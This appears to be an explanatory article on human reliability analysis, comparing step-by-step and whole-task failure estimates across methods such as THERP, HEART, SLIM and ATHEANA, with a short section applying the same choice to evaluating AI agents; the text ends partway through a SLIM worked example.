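# Step-by-step and whole-task estimates of failure in human reliability analysis and for AI agents

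## How a failure probability is put on a task with many steps

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that identifies possible human errors and estimates their probability. It grew out of work on the reliability of American nuclear weapons. Ronald Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, dates the first formal method to 1962, when Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Nuclear power stations adopted HRA in the 1970s, and the oil industry, chemical works and air-traffic control followed. An analysis usually estimates the probability that a person or crew will fail at a defined task. Most tasks worth analysing have many steps, so the analyst has to decide whether to estimate a probability for each step or for the whole task.

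Restoring a valve line-up after maintenance, for example, is a task with many steps. Once a team has finished work on a standby cooling pump, an operator follows a written procedure to return each of the ten valves around the pump to its working position, ticking off each one. If one valve stays shut, the pump may start when needed but deliver nothing. Something similar happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, where two closed valves kept auxiliary feedwater from the steam generators at the start of the accident.

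A decomposed estimate is a failure probability built by estimating the steps of a task and combining them. For the valve line-up, an analyst can estimate how likely the operator is to get each of the ten valves wrong, then calculate how likely the line-up is to be wrong somewhere. A holistic estimate is a failure probability assigned to the whole action without estimating its steps. In this case, the analyst directly estimates how likely this operator, with this procedure and on this shift, is to leave the pump unusable.

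### What the probability refers to

A human error probability (HEP) is the chance, per opportunity, that a person or crew fails at a defined task or step. Boring gives a range from 1 in 100,000, for very reliable performance, to 1, for certain failure, and says skilled actions usually fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

The glossary of the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Guidelines for Preventing Human Error in Process Safety* (1994), a handbook for the chemical industry, defines human error probability as either the probability of an error during a job within a defined period or the probability that the operator fails to provide the required function in the required time. An error under the first definition may not cause a failure under the second. For example, an operator who turns the wrong handwheel, notices and turns it back has made an error, but the pump still works. HRA specialists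 use the term "recovery" for noticing and correcting an error before it makes the task fail. Where recovery is common, errors are much more frequent than task failures.

A performance shaping factor (PSF) is a condition such as stress, training or time pressure that raises or lowers an error probability. In the simplest calculation, given in the National Academies' *Human Reliability Analysis*, the analyst takes a nominal HEP, which is a default rate for that kind of action, and multiplies it by a number for the factor. The number is above 1 if the condition makes errors more likely and below 1 if it makes them less likely. For example, a stress factor of 5 raises a nominal HEP of 1% to 5%. Boring found that the number of factors an analyst has to consider ranges from one (the time available) to fifty, depending on the method.

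### Why a risk model needs one number per failure event

Analysts usually want an HEP as an input to a larger analysis. In the nuclear industry, this is a probabilistic risk assessment, which models how equipment faults and human failures can combine into an accident. The model includes an event tree, which branches wherever a function may work or fail. Fault trees trace each lost function back to its causes, joining them through AND gates, where all of them must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. As Boring explains, every node in the sequence has two outcomes. The analyst needs a probability for each node to calculate the chance of an end state such as core damage. Engineering data usually supply that probability for a pump or a relay, but HRA has to supply it where the node depends on an operator.

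The handbook's fifth chapter, *Qualitative and Quantitative Prediction of Human Error in Risk Assessment*, shows how much one such number can affect a risk estimate, using the example of a tank of flammable liquid that workers fill from tank trucks. Human errors dominate the calculated frequency of a major release from the start. The analyst then notices that a worker could open the wrong valve during unloading, because the valves look alike, the labels are poor and the procedure is unclear. If that error is given a high probability, the calculation gives about one major release every three years. The calculated frequency is considerably lower if the analyst assumes that nobody confuses the valves and that an operator would see liquid escaping from an overfilled tank and shut off the truck.

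For the cooling pump, the risk model needs the probability of "pump unavailable because valves were left closed", however many valves the operator handled. This is a human failure event (HFE), a human failure that disables some plant function and enters the risk model as one event. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) takes its definition from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and calls the HFE the basic unit of analysis for the human part of the model. An HFE usually covers many steps, so an analyst who estimates step by step must combine the results before the model can use them.

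### From ten steps to one number

Suppose the operator has a 1% chance of setting each of the ten valves wrongly. Suppose also that an error at one valve has no bearing on the next, that nobody catches errors, and that a single wrong valve is enough to disable the pump. The operator then succeeds only by getting every valve right, and the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.904. What remains is the chance of failure:

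P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

A task that needs all ten of its independent steps to succeed, each with a 1% chance of failure, fails 9.6% of the time. If the steps have different error probabilities, the analyst multiplies their success probabilities and subtracts the product from 1.

Adding the ten probabilities gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice the occasions when the operator gets two valves wrong. This overestimate hardly matters for short tasks with small probabilities, but it matters for long ones. A task with a hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of failure, fails 63% of the time, while addition gives 100%.

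The total depends heavily on the error rate for a single step. If the rate per valve is 0.1% instead of 1%, the line-up fails 1.0% of the time instead of 9.6%, so a tenfold mistake about the steps produces a nearly tenfold mistake about the task. Recovery, in which someone catches and corrects an error, can matter as much. If a second person checks the valves and catches nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate leaves 0.1% uncorrected, and the total is again 1.0%. If the checker catches only half, the total is 4.9%. A decomposed estimate therefore needs a figure for recovery as well as one for error, and the recovery figure may be harder to find. An analyst who inspected several hundred finished line-ups would need neither, because errors that had been corrected would not be counted as failures.

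Independence is a strong assumption as well. An operator who is working from the wrong page will probably get more than one valve wrong.

### Where one failure event ends

The analyst has to decide which steps to list and where the task begins and ends, though all of the above takes both as given. Boring (2014) notes in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that no authoritative definition exists of what belongs in a human failure event (HFE), and suggests grouping together all actions tied to one hardware failure. Under that rule, the ten valves count as one event. Entering them as ten separate events can distort the result, raising the overall probability under OR gates in the fault tree and lowering it under AND gates.

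The AND case is more worrying for safety. If two of the valves are on parallel pipes and either pipe alone can carry enough water, the pump's function is lost only if both valves stay closed. An AND gate combining two independent 1% failures gives a probability of 0.01%. But an operator who skips a page of the procedure may leave both valves closed, which the 0.01% figure doesn't account for.

Analysts also find their HFEs in different ways. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Definitions of Human Failure Events in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2014) describes nuclear analysts as starting from hardware that can fail and asking what a person could do, or neglect to do, to make it fail. Analysts in the petroleum industry more often start from a task analysis, a structured breakdown of what people do on the job, and then ask which of the possible errors matter for safety. The nuclear approach is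 good at finding omitted steps, because the procedure lists them, but much less good at finding actions that nobody asked for. Ideally both approaches would lead to the same set of events, but Boring sees no guarantee that they do.

The methods also disagree on how large an HFE should be. THERP analysts originally ended an event where one piece of work no longer affected the next. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, compared several later methods. They found that the examples for ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Error Analysis, which the US nuclear regulator published in 2000) treat HFEs as failures of high-level objectives. In SPAR-H, a simplified worksheet method from 2005, the failure of a single task may qualify. They propose defining the HFE as the failed state of an objective, such as diagnosing what has gone wrong in the plant. An objective consists of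 functions, and functions consist of tasks. Boring credits THERP with introducing human failure events, but Paglioni and colleagues date the term to some twenty years after THERP, in the work that led to ATHEANA.

The way analysts divide a task can change the probability they estimate. Boring and Joe point to a European benchmark exercise in which some teams divided the same human failure event more finely than others and arrived at lower probabilities. So when two methods give different probabilities for an event, the analysts may have divided it differently while holding much the same view of the operator.

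### Two meanings of decomposition

The word "decomposition" also causes confusion because HRA authors use it for two operations. An analyst can divide the task, which for the line-up means ten valve movements. An analyst can also divide the causes of failure into factors such as time pressure, labelling, experience and the quality of the procedure, rate each factor, and compute a probability from the ratings. These factors can apply to a single valve or to the whole line-up, so an analyst can divide the causes without dividing the task.

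Boring, Gertman and colleagues (2005), in *Human reliability analysis in the U.S. nuclear power industry*, sort methods into "atomistic" and "holistic" ones. The atomistic approach assumes that "events and their causes can be decomposed and individually quantified", which covers both splitting a task into steps and splitting a failure into causes. They class four methods as atomistic, namely THERP, its shortened version ASEP, SPAR-H, and SLIM-MAUD, a computer-aided form of the Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM). Their example of a holistic method is ATHEANA, in which the analyst typically quantifies the entire event as an indivisible whole. Boring (2007), in *A Review of Expertise and Judgment Processes for Risk Estimation*, explained atomistic judgement using SPAR-H and its eight performance shaping factors, an example that involves causes but not steps.

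The process-safety handbook instead contrasts a decomposition approach, in which the analyst breaks the task into elements and quantifies each, with a global approach, in which the analyst assigns one probability without explicit reference to the task's internal structure. This distinction does not depend on causes, so SLIM can fall on either side of it. An analyst using SLIM rates a whole task, a subtask or a single step on a set of factors and converts the ratings into a probability. The handbook's author, David Embrey of the consultancy Human Reliability Associates, was also first author of the 1984 report on SLIM. In his worked example, he rates four separate operations in filling a chlorine tanker, such as closing the test valve, but he also recommends SLIM for global estimates of whole tasks.

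SPAR-H similarly divides causes finely but tasks hardly at all. According to Boring's review of top-down and bottom-up definitions, its documentation contains no explicit guidance on dividing a task beyond treating diagnosis and action separately, and the analyst is supposed to start with an HFE that is already defined. ATHEANA is the standard example of a holistic method, but it still involves some division of the event. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a procedure in which experts estimate the probability of an unsafe action in a context that makes error likely. One HFE may involve several unsafe actions, and Boring finds the instructions for combining them underspecified.

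| Method | Division of the task | Division of the causes | Label in Boring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | Into single steps | Partial: the analyst adjusts step probabilities for stress and other conditions | Atomistic |
| SLIM | Optional | Into rated factors | Atomistic |
| SPAR-H | Into diagnosis and action at most | Into eight factors | Atomistic |
| ATHEANA | Into unsafe actions at most | None in the final estimate: experts judge the action in its context | Holistic |

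Both classifications are sound for their own purposes, but they draw different distinctions. Using SLIM to rate the whole valve line-up produces a holistic estimate as defined above, because no step gets its own probability, even though Boring and colleagues would call the method atomistic. A good or bad result for "atomistic" methods as a group is therefore rather weak evidence of whether dividing a task into steps helps.

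### The same choice for AI agents

In current AI research, an agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as running code or using tools. To repair a software fault, an agent might open a dozen files, edit two of them, run the tests, and edit one file again after a test fails. Each action is a step, and the complete attempt is a run (research papers also call its record a trajectory). An evaluator can measure how often single steps go wrong and compute the agent's failure probability from those rates, which gives a per-step estimate. Or the evaluator can let the agent attempt the task many times and take the share of complete runs that fail, which gives a whole-run estimate. As with the valves, there is a choice of method because whoever relies on the agent wants one figure for the task, while the errors and corrections happen at the steps. Serious events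 at nuclear plants are so rare that HRA analysts have often had to rely on expert judgement, whereas an evaluator can often repeat an agent's task hundreds of times and count the failures. Counting gets harder when a run takes days or when the failure of interest is very rare, and step-level data then become more attractive. But an agent's steps have no natural size. A step could be one tool call, one message or one line of reasoning, so the same run might contain twenty steps or two hundred, and an error rate per step means little until the evaluator has defined a step.

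## The case for dividing the task: THERP

THERP took its present shape in the years after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of American nuclear power stations. Swain (1978) reported in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* that he and Henry Guttmann of Sandia Laboratories had spent two years expanding that study's human error analyses into a handbook. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued a draft, the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, for interim use and comment. Guttmann and Swain published the 699-page final version in 1983.

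The Handbook contains the models and the tables of error probabilities. Its companion volume, Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), sets out the steps of an analysis in order and works through one example from start to finish. About thirty people tried the practice problems in its appendix, and the authors used the results to revise both books.

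### The procedure

Bell and Swain's example is a small loss-of-coolant accident, in which water leaks from the reactor's cooling circuit. The engineers who build the risk model mark the steps of the emergency procedure that matter to the safety systems, and assume that the crew has already diagnosed the leak. The HRA analyst then estimates how likely the crew is to get the marked steps wrong about an hour after the leak begins.

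The analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk through the procedure, ideally at the control panels, until the analyst could nearly do the job. The analyst also learns what the procedure's terms mean at that plant. At the example plant, to "verify" that a valve is open means to check it and open it if it is closed.

A task analysis then divides the procedure into small units of behaviour. For each unit, the analyst records the equipment, the action, the signal that shows it has worked, and the likely errors. These include errors of omission, where the operator leaves out a step, and errors of commission, where the operator does it wrongly, for example by choosing the wrong switch or turning the right one the wrong way. The units follow the operator's view of the work, so one unit may cover several hand movements. The analyst assigns a single omission error to four valve switches that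 sit together and share a line of the procedure, because an operator who forgets one will forget them all. The fourth has a similar-looking switch beside it, so the analyst adds a selection error for that switch alone. The analysis identifies 27 possible errors in the control-room part of the procedure.

The analyst enters these errors on an HRA event tree, a diagram in which each step branches into success on the left and failure on the right. The steps run down the page in time order, and each branch has a probability that is conditional on the outcomes of the steps above it. If a single error would fail the task, the analyst follows only the path on which every step succeeds, and ends each failure branch where it leaves that path.

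Each failure branch then needs a nominal HEP from the Handbook's tables. For omissions, the value depends mainly on the kind of instructions the operator is following. For errors of commission it depends on the equipment. These are some of the values that Bell and Swain use:

| Error | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|
| Omitting a step of a long written procedure, tick boxes properly used | 0.003 |
| Omitting a step of a long written procedure without tick boxes | 0.01 |
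| Omitting a step when the operator does not use the written procedure | 0.05 |
| Choosing the wrong switch among similar ones that only labels tell apart | 0.003 |
| Choosing the wrong switch when a clear layout groups switches by function | 0.001 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Misreading a chart recorder | 0.006 |
| Misreading a graph | 0.01 |

Each value is the median of a range. Most have an error factor of 3, so the analyst divides and multiplies the median by 3 to get bounds that should contain the middle 90% of cases. For an HEP of 0.01, the bounds are about 0.003 and 0.03.

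The values in the tables assume experienced staff in normal conditions, so the analyst next adjusts them for performance shaping factors. To account for the stress of an emergency, Bell and Swain double the HEP of a simple step and multiply the HEP of a "dynamic" task, such as keeping track of changing readings, by five. The HEP for misreading the pressure chart rises from 0.006 to 0.03. They double the values again for people working in protective clothing outside the control room, which raises the HEP for an omission from 0.01 to 0.04, and they concede that some analysts may find this too pessimistic.

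The analyst next accounts for dependence, the degree to which failing or succeeding at one step changes the chance of failing at another. The analyst chooses one of five levels, from zero to complete, and the Handbook gives a formula for each. The same formulas apply when a colleague might notice the error. In the example, a second operator is busy on the telephone but would still catch about half of the first operator's mistakes, so the probability of the chart error drops from 0.03 to about 0.015.

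The risk modellers first decide which of the 27 errors would defeat the safety systems. Nine would, 16 would not, and two go to a separate analysis. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in failure. The nine errors give a total failure probability of 0.082.

Analysts usually add further recovery last, to save effort. Leaving it out makes the total too high, so if the task looks unimportant even with this overestimate, they can stop. Otherwise they add one recovery at a time. In the example, an alarm sounds when a water tank runs low, which gives the operator a second prompt to switch to another source. Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are sounding at once and that the operator fails to respond to this one 5% of the time. Adding the alarm brings the total down to 0.073.

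### A tree with three steps

For a smaller example tree, suppose an operator must choose the right switch for one valve (step A), carry out an instruction from a long procedure without tick boxes (step B), and choose the right switch for a second valve (step C). The tabled error probabilities are 0.003, 0.01 and 0.003. An error in any step fails the task, and errors in different steps are independent. In a second version, a checker looks only at step B and misses 10% of the errors there, independently of the operator.

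| Path to failure | No checker | Checker at B |
|---|---|---|
| Error at A | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| A right, uncorrected error at B | 0.997 × 0.01 = 0.00997 | 0.997 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00100 |
| A right, B right or corrected, error at C | 0.997 × 0.99 × 0.003 = 0.00296 | 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.003 = 0.00299 |
| Total | 0.016 | 0.007 |

The checker at step B cuts the failure probability by more than half, because that step accounts for nearly two thirds of it. If the same person checked step A instead, just as reliably, the total would fall only to 0.013, because there are fewer errors at A to catch.

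### Why work at the level of the step

People in every industry choose switches, read meters and skip lines of instructions, and they do so far more often than they deal with reactor leaks. Advocates of decomposition therefore argue that an error rate from one setting may apply in another. Bell and Swain hold that the analyst should compare the behaviour that tasks demand, and that two tasks can be very similar even when the equipment differs.

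In 1983 this had only partly been achieved. Bell and Swain write that records of human error were scarce, that most of the Handbook's values were extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants, and that its uncertainty bounds came from judgement. They also remark that many of the values are identical, which suggests that errors were sorted into rough orders of magnitude rather than measured individually. Still, a step-level estimate is easy to correct. Bell and Swain tell analysts to replace a tabled value wherever better data exist, and someone who has counted skipped steps at a particular plant can change one branch without changing the rest of the tree.

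A second reason to divide the task is that it helps analysts account for recovery. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, point out that each error has its own opportunities for correction, and that THERP's tree made analysts consider them one by one. Later methods assessed recovery for the whole human failure event, which makes it easier to lose track of which correction belongs to which error.

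One of Bell and Swain's practice problems shows how much detail this can involve. After the monthly test of an emergency diesel generator, an operator has to leave it set to start automatically. There are three ways to miss that step:

- The operator does not use the written procedure (5%) and then forgets the step (5%), which gives 0.0025.
- The operator uses the procedure but neglects its tick boxes (half the time) and omits the step (1%), which gives 0.0048.
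- The operator uses the tick boxes properly and still omits the step (0.3%), which gives 0.0014.

The total failure probability is about 0.009. Bell and Swain then add a second person to check the switch. The check fails if the supervisor forgets to order it (1%), the checker forgets to do it (0.1%), or the checker misses the wrong setting because they see what they expected to see (5%). About 6% of errors therefore go uncaught, which lowers the failure probability to roughly 0.0005. Bell and Swain warn that adding a checker does not usually help this much.

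The time of the check matters too. If nobody finds the error before the next monthly test, the generator stays out of action for the whole 720 hours. The chance that it is unavailable at any given moment is

U = p × d / T

where p is the probability of an uncorrected error, d is the average time the generator then stays unavailable, and T is the time between tests. With no check in between, d equals T and U is 0.009. An inspection halfway through the month that misses 5% of errors gives d = 360 + 0.05 × 360 = 378 hours, and U falls to 0.0047. That is only about half the original figure, whereas a check of similar quality straight after the test removes some 94% of it.

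Designers want step-level results for a different purpose. Helping users to spot equipment, policies and written procedures that invite error is the second stated aim of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, as the final version is catalogued. In the loss-of-coolant example, the two largest error probabilities belong to reading the pressure chart and reading a graph of pressure against temperature. Bell and Swain work out what better displays would be worth:

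| Version of the control room | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Original displays, with the tank alarm | 0.073 |
| Digital pressure meter in place of the chart recorder | 0.060 |
| Clearer graph | 0.055 |
| Both changes | 0.042 |

Another of their problems compares two layouts for the same job, restoring an emergency cooling pump after a test. In the good layout, the operator can omit any of three steps, each with probability 0.003, and the pump is left unusable about 1% of the time. In the poor one, two switches are located apart, among others that look similar, and the operator must hold each until its valve has finished moving. A hand-operated valve also sticks, has an unclear label and has no position indicator. The tree now has ten possible errors instead of three, and the failure probability is about 3%. From that figure alone, the plant's manager could tell that something was wrong,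 but not whether to move the switches or replace the valve. These gains are calculated, not observed, so they are only as reliable as the tabulated differences in error probability, such as that between a chart recorder and a digital meter.

Some users of HRA have no risk model to start from. Boring and colleagues cite the example of the American petroleum industry, where regulators require little probabilistic risk assessment but companies want help designing safer systems. Without a list of failure events, the analyst builds one from the task, and its individual steps are the natural place to start.

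The most recent of these reasons comes from simulation. In a dynamic analysis, a computer model of an operator interacts with a computer model of the plant. The simulated operator has to read something, decide and act before the plant can respond, so the program needs an error probability for each step. Boring and colleagues use GOMS-HRA, which is based on an established way of describing skilled work called Goals, Operators, Methods and Selection rules. GOMS-HRA divides activity into basic units, such as checing something, retrieving information, giving an instruction or making a decision. One step of a written procedure may contain several of these units.

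They applied it to a station blackout, in which a plant loses first the electricity grid and then its backup diesel generators. The simulation covered more than fifty procedure steps. As the plant's condition changed, the program updated performance shaping factors, such as available time and complexity, and recalculated the HEP of each step. The typical HEP was about 0.0028 after the loss of the grid and 0.0041 after the loss of the diesels. A single probability for the whole response could not have changed with the plant in this way. But GOMS-HRA did not include a method for combining its many small probabilities into the single number that a conventional risk model needs, which Boring and colleagues describe as a basic mismatch.

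### Errors that a list of hardware failures misses

Advocates also argue that dividing the task helps analysts find errors. According to Boring and Joe, the top-down approach, which starts from the hardware, tends to miss errors of commission and latent errors, while the bottom-up approach, which starts from the task, is more likely to find them. Latent errors are typically made by designers, managers or maintenance staff, and cause damage later, when they combine with something else. Active errors, such as a control-room operator pressing the wrong button, take effect almost at once.

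Boring and Joe cite a 2001 review of significant events at American nuclear plants that identified 270 human errors. Every event involved more than one error, and latent errors were four times as common as active ones.

Their main case is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout in April 2010 caused the largest oil spill in American history. The well had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and seals meant to close it in an emergency. A month before the accident, the crew closed the preventer's rubber ring seal around the drill pipe and dragged the pipe's joints through it. Witnesses later saw pieces of rubber in the drilling fluid, and apparently nobody tested the seal afterwards. One of the preventer's two control units was also known to be faulty. Drilling was about five weeks behind schedule, and on the day of the accident managers decided to hold back the well with seawater instead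 of heavier drilling mud, over the chief driller's objections. An analyst who began with the hardware would certainly have listed "blowout preventer fails", but that entry would not have led them to the decisions to carry on with a damaged one.

The case is persuasive about what top-down lists leave out, but less persuasive about THERP. In Bell and Swain's procedure, the analyst starts from steps that the risk modellers have already marked, and only occasionally considers acts that the written procedure does not call for. A THERP analyst would note that an operator might choose the wrong switch, but would not usually ask which wrong switch or what that switch would do. It is also much easier to list the decisions that mattered after an inquiry has found them. A task analysis of the drilling crew's work would include the managers' decision about seawater only if the analyst had thought to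 treat management as part of the task.

Top-down analysts can also search for errors of commission. Boring and Joe describe a Swiss method, CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment), in which analysts start from an existing risk model and look for harmful actions that operators might take while following control-room procedures. The method does not cover the latent errors of managers and designers.

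Finding an error is also separate from estimating its probability. An analyst could use a detailed task analysis to discover how the cooling pump might be left unusable, then estimate the probability of the whole event in one judgement. The risk of missing errors is therefore a reason to study the task in detail, but not to multiply step probabilities.

### What the tree leaves out

Bottom-up analysts face a similar difficulty, because a tree contains only the errors that its author thought of. Omitting an error in effect gives it a probability of zero, which lowers the estimated probability of failure. Omitting a recovery raises the estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

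In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. The full diagram had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants who saw it put about 8% of failures in the seventh branch. Another group, whose diagram lacked three of the named branches, put 14% under "all other problems", when allowing for the missing branches would have raised the figure to about 47%.

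Participants also gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, but adding detail to the branches made little difference. Splitting a cause may therefore make it seem more probable to anyone who fills in a tree by judgement. This need not raise the final estimate, however. In the European benchmark exercise, finer division was associated with lower estimates.

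The participants were judging a diagram that someone else had drawn, so they were more like a manager or regulator reading a finished analysis than the analyst who spent weeks on it. This suggests that review by outsiders is a weak safeguard against omissions. HRA event trees may be more vulnerable to omissions than the car diagram, because they normally have no branch for "all other problems".

Defenders of decomposition reply that analysts revise the tree as they work. Bell and Swain call the process "highly iterative" and expect analysts to return to earlier stages as they learn more about the plant. If an error seems unlikely, they advise keeping it in the tree and testing how much it affects the total. In their own example, the task analysis for the work outside the control room lists only the errors of the operator who goes out to do it. When they drew the tree, they noticed the omission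 and added an error at the top, that the senior operator might forget to order the work.

Boring turns this kind of revision into a seven-step routine. The analyst breaks the task into goals and subgoals, and revises the breakdown with people who know the job until it is accurate and detailed enough. The analyst then checks each subgoal against a list of errors from SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which includes operating something in the wrong direction, making the right check on the wrong object, and failing to pass on information. Boring adds four decision errors, including reaching no decision. After identifying the possible errors, the analyst screens out those that could not affect safety, groups the rest into failure events, considers the performance shaping factors and estimates probabilities.

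This is a reasonable answer for errors within the listed steps. An analyst with a checklist will remember that someone could turn the handwheel the wrong way, but is less likely to think of an event that neither the analyst nor the experts regard as part of the task. The screening that follows relies on the judgement of the same people. Interviews are also limited, because staff may describe the plant as it is meant to run. Bell and Swain write that one of the most serious mistakes an analyst can make is to assume, without looking, that a plant's staff always follow its policies.

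Diagnosis is even harder to divide into steps. Most of the Handbook's values apply to people following known rules, and Bell and Swain say that little information existed on errors of interpretation and decision. For an abnormal event, the Handbook therefore gives a holistic estimate, even though THERP is the leading decomposed method: the probability that the control-room crew as a whole has failed to diagnose the event, as a function of the time since the first clear signal. The loss-of-coolant example assumes that the crew diagnosed the leak correctly. If they had mistaken it for something else, they could have followed the wrong procedure perfectly, and the 27 errors on the tree would have had little to do with the outcome.

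## The case for rating the whole action: HEART, SLIM, ATHEANA and MERMOS

Analysts who prefer holistic estimates think that most of the failures that matter in an emergency come from errors of diagnosis, which even THERP does not divide into steps. People misread the situation, choose a plan that does not suit it, and carry out that plan competently. Adding up the chances of small slips would miss such a failure, because it can happen without any slips.

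### The argument from context

Le Bot (2003), of the French electricity company EDF, uses the accident at Three Mile Island to make this argument in *Human reliability data, human error and accident models*. A relief valve had stuck open, and water was escaping from the reactor's cooling circuit. Emergency pumps began to inject more water (safety injection), but the operators reduced the flow because they thought the circuit had too much water.

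Le Bot lists why this seemed right to the operators. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure, appeared to be rising, and they had learned that their first priority was to keep that tank from filling up. The relief valve appeared to have closed. No instrument measured how much water the circuit still held, and the procedures did not cover a leak from the top of the pressurizer.

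More than an hour into the accident, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate. The procedure required the crew to shut them down. Some operators argued against it, but the crew complied. The last pumps stopped at about the time the water began to fall below the top of the reactor core. An analyst who scored the crew step by step against the procedure would have counted the shutdown as a success.

Leaving the two feedwater valves closed was the kind of slip that THERP handles well, and the crew corrected it within eight minutes. Their mistaken diagnosis, however, lasted more than two hours.

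EDF had also run over 300 simulator tests since 1984. Le Bot reports that errors were common in these tests, but that EDF's researchers found no mechanism that produced them, and that chains of successive errors were hard to find in real incidents. For a slip to cause an accident, the operator, the rest of the crew and the procedures must all fail to correct it. If those failures were independent, they would almost never happen together, so when they do, something has probably disabled several defences at once. Le Bot attributes this to the crew having settled into a way of working that would succeed in a slightly different situation. The NRC adopted a similar principle for ATHEANA, that context drives human error.

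Suppose that misleading readings appear in 5% of emergencies, and that crews fail half the time when they do and 0.1% of the time otherwise. The overall failure probability is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 2.6%, and the misleading readings account for 96% of it. An analyst who studied only the normal case, however carefully, would report 0.1%.

The argument is strongest for emergencies, and the Three Mile Island analysis was made with hindsight. An operator can leave a valve shut after maintenance without misunderstanding anything. For errors like this, EDF used a much cruder holistic estimate. Its analysts assumed a basic probability of 0.03 that a valve or similar device was in the wrong position, however many times someone had handled it, and multiplied this by a recovery factor between 0.001 and 1.

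Holistic methods also differ in how analysts treat the situation surrounding an action. Analysts using HEART or SLIM usually take the situation as given and ask how its conditions affect the action as a whole. Those using ATHEANA or MERMOS search for situations in which failure becomes likely. Le Bot objects to any model that derives an error probability from a list of performance shaping factors, an objection that applies to HEART and SLIM as well as THERP. Reer (2007), in *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission*, likewise lists HEART and THERP among the methods that analysts usually apply to a single, normal context.

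### HEART: a task type and its multipliers

J. C. Williams introduced the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985, while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. The analyst assigns the action to one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP, and then picks out the conditions that apply from a list of 38 "error-producing conditions". These are performance shaping factors that make errors more likely, and each has a maximum effect. The analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies, and calculates:

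HEP = nominal HEP × [(E₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

where E is the maximum effect of a condition and p is the proportion, from 0 to 1. A condition with p = 0 multiplies the HEP by 1 and so changes nothing. One with p = 1 multiplies it by the full E.

*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), written for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, includes a worked example. The task is to restore a system to its original state by following procedures, with some checking. The valve line-up at the cooling pump fits the same description. The nominal human error probability (HEP) for this type of task is 0.003.

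| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced operator | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Task needs a technique opposite to the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

The HEP is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 = 0.11. If the multiplication gives more than 1, the analyst records 1.

The largest multiplier in HEART is about 17, for a person who is unfamiliar with the task. Time pressure has a multiplier of about 11 and boredom about 1.4. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which only 180 papers met their standards for error data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers unchanged because new evidence supported the old value or they found none to challenge it. They raised the other six. The multiplier for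 inconsistent displays and procedures went from 1.2 to 3, and the one for unnecessary extra team members went from 1.03 to 1.2, based on one new study of driving tests. They also added two conditions, distraction (up to 4) and time of day (2.4).

This evidence covers each condition separately, but the formula multiplies them together. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods, who generally described multiplication as a historical convention. The experiments reviewed in the paper, most of which covered only one or two conditions, pointed towards adding the effects instead. In the case above, the three conditions raise the multiplier by 0.8, 5 and 2.4, so adding these to the baseline of 1 gives 9.2 instead of 36.7, and the HEP falls from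 0.11 to 0.028.

HEART's estimate also depends on how far the analyst divides a task before rating it, and Bell and Holroyd note that the method lacks guidance on this. Under good conditions, an analyst who treats the ten-valve line-up as one task gets a failure probability of 0.003, while one who applies the same task type to each valve separately gets 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.03. HEART is therefore holistic only if the analyst applies it to the whole action.

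### SLIM: an index and two anchors

Analysts need a different approach when no table has a suitable entry. In *SLIM-MAUD*, Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) were especially concerned with misjudgements and poor decisions, which nobody can observe and count like failed valves. They assumed that experienced judges could still say which conditions matter for an action and how good they are.

Their worked example is an emergency in which a feedwater pump fails and the operator must diagnose the plant's state and step in manually. The judges first discuss every credible way of getting this wrong and choose the factors that matter. They then imagine that all the factors are as bad as they could credibly be in a real plant, and decide which one they would most like to improve. That factor gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion. Dividing each factor's points by the total gives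 weights that sum to 1. Finally, the judges rate the actual conditions from 0 (as bad as is credible) to 100 (as good as is credible).

| Factor | Points | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 100 | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Training | 50 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Time available | 30 | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Procedures | 20 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Success likelihood index | | | | 46.5 |

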